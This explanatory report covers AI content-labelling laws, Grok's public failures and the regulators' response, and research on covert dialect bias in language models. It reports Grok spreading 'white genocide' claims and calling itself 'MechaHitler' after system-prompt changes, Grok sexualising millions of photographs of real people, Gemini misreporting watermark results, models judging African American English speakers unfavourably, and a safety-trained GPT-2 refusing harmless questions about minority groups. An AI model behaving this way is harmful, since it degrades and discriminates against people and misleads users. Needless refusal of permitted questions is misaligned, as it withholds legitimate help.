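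Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio as far as is technically feasible. According to the act's text, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, and whether and when the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must offer a free tool that reads these disclosures, but they no longer have to let users add a visible label.

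| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content that providers must mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Visible labels | Deployers must label deepfakes and some public-interest text | AI providers need not offer them |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Enforcement | National authorities and the AI Office | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels |
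| Next deadline | February 2027, for shared watermark detection under the code | January 2027, for online platforms |

California's act does not cover text, which makes up much of what influence operations produce. If an operator has a chatbot write a whole article under an invented journalist's name, the act requires no mark. The penalty is also small for a large company. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year of violations would cost the company $1.8 million.

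The act depends on the platforms that show content to the public. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in posts from 1 January 2027. HaystackID reports that a ban on stripping the data begins at the same time. Until then, a platform can still remove the metadata that a compliant image generator adds.

### Tools that could not recognise their own images

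In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's user threshold. Seven had no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. Some companies may have failed because they prepared late, since the deadline had only recently passed, but the legislature had passed the original act in 2024.

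The Brennan Center found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, even their own. It tested them again after California's act took effect, and they still failed. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, attributes this to chatbots not looking for the labels. A hidden mark doesn't help a chatbot that judges a picture by its appearance. The failures don't necessarily break the law, which requires a verification tool but doesn't say that the company's chatbot must use it, even though many users will ask the chatbot.

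Connecting a chatbot to a watermark detector helps only if the chatbot reports the detector's results correctly. Google lets users ask Gemini whether a picture has a SynthID watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored photo that the White House had posted and got contradictory answers. Lead Stories (2026) later found that when users asked about another file in the same conversation, Gemini kept returning the result for the first one. Google said in July that it had fixed this fault.

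A watermark check can be very useful when the watermark is present and the detector works. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* describes one such case. OpenAI joined the SynthID programme in May 2026, but in eWeek's small test Gemini still missed a ChatGPT image. OpenAI's own tool detected an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it.

Chatbots are bad at recognising AI-generated videos that carry no watermark. NewsGuard used 40 prompts to test three of them on unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora video generator. Grok failed on 95% of the prompts, ChatGPT on 92.5% and Gemini on 78%. Specialised detectors, which look for traces of AI in the image itself, also mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, found that five such tools made this mistake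 13% of the time, and one of them did so 40% of the time. A politician could use such a result to dismiss genuine footage.

Platforms have also been unreliable at labeling AI-made content. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. In an audit published the same year, Indicator found labels on only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Both tests came before the laws took effect, so they are a baseline for judging the platforms after January 2027.

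### What a label changes in a reader's mind

Even if the mark survives and the platform shows a label, the label may not change how persuasive the content is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The argument moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this, although more than nine in ten of the participants who saw one believed it.

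Labels affect trust in news, including true news. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and written by a person or an AI. The label "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had done all the work without supervision.

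These results may be compatible because readers can judge an argument but have to take a headline largely on trust. If so, labels are least effective against the conversational persuasion in the 2025 experiments, and they harm newsrooms that use AI carefully and disclose it. The EU's exemption for text under human editorial control reduces that harm.

Labelling some content can also change how people see the rest. Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines had warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable. SB 1000's author similarly warned that visible AI labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, in a statement reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels remain the easiest way for people to learn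 where content came from. Both points are right, and hidden data doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a platform that reads the data still has to decide what to show its users.

Freshfields reports that in user tests across several member states, versions of the EU's icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were much clearer and easier to notice than those without one. But the tests measured comprehension, and a more noticeable icon could also make people more suspicious of true content.

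### Honest users keep the marks

Critics of these laws argue that honest users will leave the marks in place, while people who want to deceive will remove them or choose tools that never add them. A rough calculation with 1,000 hypothetical election pictures shows how this could mislead people. Of these pictures, 500 are genuine photographs, 450 are harmless AI images and 50 are AI images meant to deceive. In this example, 90% of the harmless AI images keep their marks, but only 20% of the deceptive ones do.

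| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 0 | 500 |
| Harmless AI images | 405 | 45 |
| Deceptive AI images | 10 | 40 |
| Share that is deceptive | 2.4% | 6.8% |

An unmarked picture is then almost three times as likely to be deceptive as a marked one, the reverse of what most people would infer from a label. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many genuine photographs there are. With 5,000 genuine photographs instead of 500, only 0.8% of the unmarked pictures would be deceptive, and a marked picture would be more likely to deceive than an unmarked one.

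Both laws leave significant gaps for deceivers. Under Article 50, someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, so a private individual who posts a deepfake doesn't have to label it. HaystackID points out that California's act doesn't prohibit distributing tools that remove provenance data. Both laws cover open-weight generators, but anyone who runs one can switch off the marking. From 2027, California will ban websites from knowingly offering downloads of models that omit the required disclosures, but sites abroad may ignore the ban.

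People who want to deceive can also add marks to real content. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, someone can feed a real photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. The photograph then looks fake to a detector, which helps anyone who wants to discredit it as evidence.

The objection is weaker for careless deceivers, of whom there are many. The creators of the McConnell deepfake left its watermark in, and propagandists have kept using ChatGPT despite repeated bans. Marking can catch some of them with little effort. But a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine, and the laws would do more harm than good if the public believed it did.

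### Certifying what is real

The best reply to the critics is to certify authentic content as well, because deceivers have a reason to remove marks that expose their fakes. Photographers have a reason to keep a certificate that helps people believe their pictures. RAND considers provenance data promising for both human-made and AI-made images. A camera can sign each photograph when it is taken, and editing software can add a signed record of every later change.

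California plans to label AI content as fake and much of the real content as real, and to show both labels online, according to the Assembly committee. From 1 January 2028, new models of cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in the state must give users the option to include a hidden disclosure, and must include it by default.

A missing certificate will prove little for years, because most people will keep their old devices. A signature shows only that a device recorded something, and someone can still photograph a fake picture on a screen or put a false caption under a genuine photograph. A person who films police violence may need to remove information that could reveal who filmed it. California prohibits verification tools from revealing personal information without consent, but other people can write software that reveals it.

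AI labels can also misrepresent people with disabilities. Disability Rights California told the committee that people with conditions such as ALS, a disease that can take away speech, use AI voices as their own. An AI label on such a recording could make their words seem fake and reveal a disability. SB 1000 exempts assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for providers that falsely claim the exemption. From 2029, the hidden disclosure must identify assistive systems. That would keep the label from making the speaker's words seem fake, but could make it more likely to reveal their disability.

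The approach is more practical for a news organisation, which can equip its photographers with signing cameras and publish the records. Readers can then check the pictures most likely to matter in an election.

### The rulings on election deepfakes

A state could also prohibit deceptive content directly, whatever tool produced it. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in 2024, but the Assembly committee reports that litigation has blocked two of them. Of the blocked laws, AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing certain deceptively altered election material, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material near an election. The third law, AB 2355, requires disclosures on campaign materials that AI has altered.

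Christopher Kohls challenged AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He had made a parody advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Elon Musk shared the advertisement in July 2024. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. Under that standard, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

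Mendez accepted that California has a strong interest in protecting elections. But the law reached well beyond defamation to material likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and it let anyone who received the material sue. He thought the state had less restrictive options, including existing defamation and fraud law and speech that corrects the falsehood. The law allowed parody if it carried a label in lettering as large as the largest text in the video. The label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video, and Mendez held that requiring it unconstitutionally compelled speech.

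Mendez struck down AB 2655 because he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore didn't need to decide whether it violated free speech.

The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend than AB 2839 because it requires the same hidden data in every picture, whatever the picture shows, and punishes nobody for an opinion. It also does less about deception, since people can still spread a fake that a company has marked correctly. Mendez's preferred remedy, correction, has to reach people in time, and the fact-checks of the Talarico video in Texas came too late for many of its viewers.

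## Grok's failures and the regulators' response

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence). It has a public account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it questions or have it alter pictures, so many of its failures happened in public. In 2025 it promoted a racist conspiracy theory and praised Hitler. Around New Year 2026 it altered huge numbers of photographs to undress the people in them. Correcting or labeling such a picture does little for the person shown, because it humiliates them even if everyone knows it is fake.

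### Two bad sets of instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. Under the modified prompt, Grok was to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI published this explanation the following night and, according to The Decoder, restored the earlier prompt. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, blaming a former OpenAI employee after Grok briefly censored some sources.

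The person behind the May edit bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how Grok treated a Jewish-sounding surname as evidence of hatred of white people and named Hitler as the man to deal with it. NPR connected this to an instruction added to Grok's prompt the weekend before, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday 8 July and paused Grok's text replies the same day.

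xAI blamed something else. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company said a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers tested the instructions to find which ones were responsible, and settled on three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI deleted the old code, reworked the system and apologised that Friday.

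xAI's account has better evidence behind it, since its engineers could rerun Grok with and without each line, but outsiders couldn't repeat those tests. The company evidently believed its own findings. The Decoder reports that the revised prompt again told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, now on condition that it had empirical evidence for them. The review promised in May was meant to stop a rogue employee, and it did not stop a routine update from doing similar damage.

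### Why three sentences can outweigh training

Editing a system prompt changes the text the model responds to, but not the model's parameters. That text also includes the user's message and, on X, the earlier posts in the thread. Both the reward for an answer and the starting model's probability of giving it depend on this text. If the system prompt includes an instruction to match the user's tone, a hateful reply to a hateful post can earn a high reward for following that instruction. The starting model is also more likely to give such a reply after a page of similar posts.

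Suppose training has reduced hateful replies to one in 10,000. If new instructions multiply the odds of one by 1,000, the rate rises to about one in 11. The rate would be even higher without the original training, but it is still too high for a public account with millions of readers. InstructGPT had shown the same weakness in 2022, when it was more toxic than GPT-3 if asked to be.

xAI found that the instructions made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. Grok's own replies then made the problem worse, because a hateful reply became part of the input for the next one.

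Prompt edits can be undone as quickly as they are made, so xAI could end the July episode within a day, but they are much less effective at permanently removing a tendency. Maginative (2025) reports that Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The next version, Grok 4, showed new problems days later. When asked its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke, and when asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. xAI adjusted the prompts again, according to Willison (2025).

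### Three million images in eleven days

In December 2025, xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok. Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and demand rose sharply. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many were photographs of real women, and some of children, that users had asked Grok to sexualise.

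The CCDH estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced from a random sample of 20,000, out of about 4.6 million images Grok generated from 29 December. It used an AI tool to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Each sampled image represents about 230 in the whole, so the estimates are roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

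The first figure has almost no sampling error. The second is based on only 101 images, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly.

The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It didn't look at users' requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of invented people. Conger and colleagues separately used two AI models, manually checked some of the results, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the images sexualised women. Either count far exceeds the 43,000 videos that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted at its peak.

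xAI reacted more slowly than it had in July. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". About five days later X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online.

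The company could have switched off image editing for everyone on the first day, as it had done with Grok's text replies in July. It may have been reluctant to lose the traffic. X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

Grok's safety team was also small. It had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a report based on internal documents and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Three people working 40 hours each would cover 120 of the 168 hours in a week, so if this was the team that xAI had promised in May, it could not have kept watch around the clock. Even a larger team might not have prevented the scandal, since more senior people probably made the decision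 to launch the feature with so few limits.

### Eleven months of enforcement

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Other authorities opened investigations, and people affected went to court. None of the cases below had produced a penalty over the images by early December 2026.

| Case | Decided | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X, UK | Part on protecting children from harmful content set aside, without findings | Whether X failed to protect people from illegal content |
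| European Commission's investigation of X | Nothing | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok |
| Women's proposed class action, California | They may stay anonymous, and the case stays in California | Whether the company is liable |
| Minnesota's law against nudification tools | A judge refused to block it | Any final ruling on xAI's challenge |
| Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits | Nothing | Liability, penalties and orders to change |
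| EU ban on nudification tools | In force since 2 December | First enforcement |

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. In February and March it tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the regulator found that unverified accounts could, in some circumstances, still reach pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom then set that part of the case aside for the time being to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

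The narrower case should move faster, but it was still at an early stage. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It promised another update before the end of the year. The investigation covers only X. The duties involved apply to services where users encounter one another's content, and they are hard to apply to a chatbot that makes a picture for one person in private.

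The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks properly and whether it sent the Commission a report on Grok before adding features that could seriously change those risks. The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. The investigation behind that fine took two years, and at the same pace a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

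X is contesting the earlier fine with support from the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). It also proposed changes to its product in response to the fine, and the Commission accepted them in July (Boursorama, 2026, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*).

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's claim that the companies misled the public about their safeguards and that charging for image generation "simply made that generation profitable". The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Its evidence includes Grok's system prompts, which xAI began publishing after the May scandal to restore trust. Virginia says these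 prompts included an instruction to "assume good intent" and barely restricted sexual content.

The women suing xAI in California have won only procedural rulings so far. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them stay anonymous. xAI later failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

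### Free expression and the blame on users

xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions" that most others reject. Its defence of that choice is that adults should be free to ask, and that those who break the law should answer for it themselves. X warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a user, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports.

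That month the company also challenged a Minnesota law that bans apps and websites from letting people make sexualised images of others without their consent. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) puts the possible fine at $500,000. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, although the Justice Department had sided with the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Some of Musk's critics took the free-speech problem seriously. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is not narrowly tailored, the same kind of defect that helped get California's law on election deepfakes struck down.

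The company doesn't defend the worst images as free expression. It told Rankin's news agency that explicit pictures of real people made without their consent have "no place" on X or in Grok. A remaining worry is that heavy fines will lead developers to block lawful pictures too. That worry is reasonable when harmful requests are rare, because most of a filter's blocks are then mistakes, but harmful requests to Grok were more common. Suppose only one request in ten was harmful, and a filter caught 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and nine harmless ones. Suing users afterwards protects victims less, because their pictures are already public.

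### The EU's ban, and the case for enforcing older law

On 2 December the EU banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built to make such material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. General image generators like Grok therefore need safeguards too. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

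That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten had received over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known about the date for months. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading.

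Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced the DSA. The act already requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

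She also found that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. She asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation if it can't enforce the act against content that is so clearly illegal.

Her argument is convincing for X. The Commission could have demanded an assessment of Grok without waiting for a new ban, and a second law won't help if nobody enforces the first. It is less convincing for the nudification sites, since the risk-assessment duties she relies on apply only to very large platforms. (Her claim that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse also goes beyond the CCDH's evidence, because 23,000 was an estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image was not a legal test.)

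Adding a chapter on Grok might not have changed much either, because a company that rates its risk of spreading abuse material as low could have rated its chatbot as low risk too.

### Belli's outside inspectors

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, wants the law to require outside audits of chatbots. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), he objects that both the EU's AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, rely mainly on self-assessment. The developer decides what counts as harmful, chooses the test, runs it and publishes the result, and nobody else has to confirm it.

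Voluntary openness is no substitute, because companies can withdraw it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024. Belli prefers the model of European food law, which defines what is safe, requires businesses to document their procedures, and has public inspectors take samples.

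He points out that chatbots are harder to inspect than social media, since only the user and the company see a conversation. Conger and colleagues and the CCDH could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them publicly. When X restricted the public account but not the app, it reduced the harm that victims suffered in public but left outsiders unable to measure what continued in private.

An inspector with legal powers could demand the company's records or, as Ofcom did, use its own accounts to test the product. Such audits would work best where the law already defines what is forbidden, as it does for sexual images of children. They would be much riskier for political answers, because the authority that defines a safe answer would also decide what a chatbot may say about the government.

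## Dialect prejudice that feedback training leaves in place

Feedback training has reduced open racism in AI models far more than covert bias, which is harder to see. Anyone who read Grok's praise of Hitler could see what was wrong with it, but a model that rates one job applicant slightly below another leaves no such evidence. The same model may reject every racist statement a tester shows it.

### The same message in two dialects

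Linguists have long tested people's attitudes to dialects by playing them the same message in two dialects and asking what the speaker is like. Since the content is the same, any difference in the answers comes from the dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues applied this method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

The researchers compared African American English (AAE) with Standard American English. AAE has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly. They placed 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard translations in unfinished sentences that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". For each adjective on a list, they then recorded the probability that a model gave it as the next word.

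For an adjective x, the association score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where a_i is the sentence with the i-th AAE tweet, s_i is the one with its translation, and n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after one AAE tweet and 1% after the translation. The log ratio for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. If a second pair shows no difference, the average is about 0.35. The team also averaged over several wordings of the sentence, because small changes in wording can shift a model's predictions.

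Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the results with surveys, the first from 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives for ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives when sentences explicitly named Black people.

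Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not simply rating every dialect or every departure from standard spelling lower. A second set of tweets, in which the AAE and standard texts had different meanings, gave similar results overall.

### Jobs and verdicts

The same method works with occupations in place of adjectives. The models associated AAE speakers less strongly with jobs, especially those that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard. Across occupations with a prestige rating, the association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

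Hofmann and colleagues then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models favoured conviction for 68.7% of AAE tweets and 62.1% of standard ones. In trials where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE tweets and 22.8% of standard ones. The team compared the probabilities of the two outcomes instead of asking for a verdict, which some models would have refused to give.

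No court decides a case this way, so the percentages don't measure the effect in a real trial, where other evidence would matter more. But they show that dialect alone can change a decision. This is a bigger concern in hiring, where a short text may be most of what a screener sees.

### Why raters miss it

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no feedback training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated each model's top five adjectives for each group on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for Black people named explicitly. For speakers of African American English (AAE), it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

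The paper describes feedback training as widening the gap between overt and covert prejudice. On these figures, the gap grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1 because the overt stereotypes improved, not because the covert ones got measurably worse. A developer who tested only for overt racism would still wrongly conclude that the problem had nearly gone.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The format of the data makes this hard to fix, because raters compare two answers to the same prompt. They can easily mark down a slur, but covert bias is a difference between answers to two prompts, one in each dialect. A rater who sees only that a model called an applicant's letter unprofessional cannot know that it would have praised the same letter in Standard English.

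GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in more than its feedback training, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by training a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, themselves. They used three feedback methods, including DPO, with preference data that Anthropic had released in 2022. The training changed the model's overt biases fairly easily but left the covert ones nearly the same. Longer training, two other preference datasets and a different starting model made little difference.

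Llama 3's covert associations were less uniformly negative than what Hofmann's group had found. The model associated both very good and very bad traits with AAE, and neutral ones with Standard English. But when the tweets differed in meaning, almost every model Barnhart's team tested linked AAE to less prestigious jobs. The team also did little training compared with a commercial developer. Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3 had shifted further from the starting model, though the team thought it had picked up new biases.

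Reward models can worsen dialect prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) found that they generally score replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American English (AAE), even when the user writes in AAE. A language model trained on those scores learns to steer the conversation away from the user's dialect.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Word associations can also reveal covert bias, as Bai, Wang and colleagues showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (*PNAS*, 2025), first released as the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with ideas. For example, a model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has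 to attach a man's or a woman's name to each.

The score is the share of career words that the model pairs with the man's name, plus the share of family words that it pairs with the woman's name, minus 1. If a model pairs "Ben" with six of seven career words and "Julia" with five of seven family words, it scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means it showed no preference.

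Bai and colleagues tested models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15. The models included GPT-4, which did well on standard bias tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same gap between explicit and implicit bias in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

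Attaching a name to a word does not harm anyone, and a model that must choose between two names has to use some pattern, so the result is weaker evidence of unfair treatment than a difference in hiring recommendations would be. But it is good evidence that developers can learn little about a model's underlying associations from the fact that it passes a test of stated opinions.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

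The gap persists in newer models, although it has changed. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both dialects. On average, they called the AAE version professional 77 percentage points less often and its writer hireable 31 points less often. All 19 models judged the AAE version less favourably on both questions.

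The hiring result is more troubling than the result on professional tone because the hiring question concerns the person. The tone question is partly about style, and many human readers would also call a casual dialect less professional in a job application. Törnberg made the AAE texts by applying a list of known dialect features to standard texts, so they may contain more of these features than real applications do. That could exaggerate the gap, since Hofmann's group had found that more dialect features produced stronger stereotypes.

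Names had the opposite effect on hiring. Every model rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names in otherwise identical texts, by about 3 points on average. The difference for Arab names was almost 8 points. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected because unequal treatment of names is the easiest kind of racial bias to test for and the most embarrassing to be caught with. Yet 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with white names.

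Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai's word test, with and without reasoning, on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
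| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the most informative because the same model took both versions of the test, and its score fell by more than two thirds. Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes, such as the one linking race and guilt. It hardly helped with skin tone and had no effect on associations unrelated to social groups. The models that improved may therefore have detected a familiar stereotype and avoided it. If so, reasoning would help less with dialect, where the text never mentions a group, but Apsel and Jones did not test that.

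Dialect bias also depends on how a product presents people to the model. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, either one at a time or in pairs with the same meaning. Bias against AAE was generally larger when the tweets were rated in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, grew by 52%. Employers request this kind of comparison when they ask a model to rank applicants.

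Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in, and in the paired test this often made the bias worse. They take this as evidence against Hofmann's finding that feedback training had reduced overt prejudice. But Hofmann's team had named a race rather than a dialect. Both results could be right if developers trained their models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the name of a dialect.

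### When safety data singles out groups

Feedback training can also create unequal treatment that the original model did not have. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the preference data that Barnhart's team used. Anthropic had collected one part of the data by asking workers to hold helpful conversations with a model, and the other by asking them to provoke harmful replies. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmful part, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpful part.

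The team trained three older models on the data, choosing models with little earlier safety training so that any change would come from the dataset. They then asked harmless questions about discrimination, repeating each one with 50 different group names. The version of GPT-2 trained on all the data had apparently learned to treat the name of a minority as a sign of danger. It refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% of those about older people.

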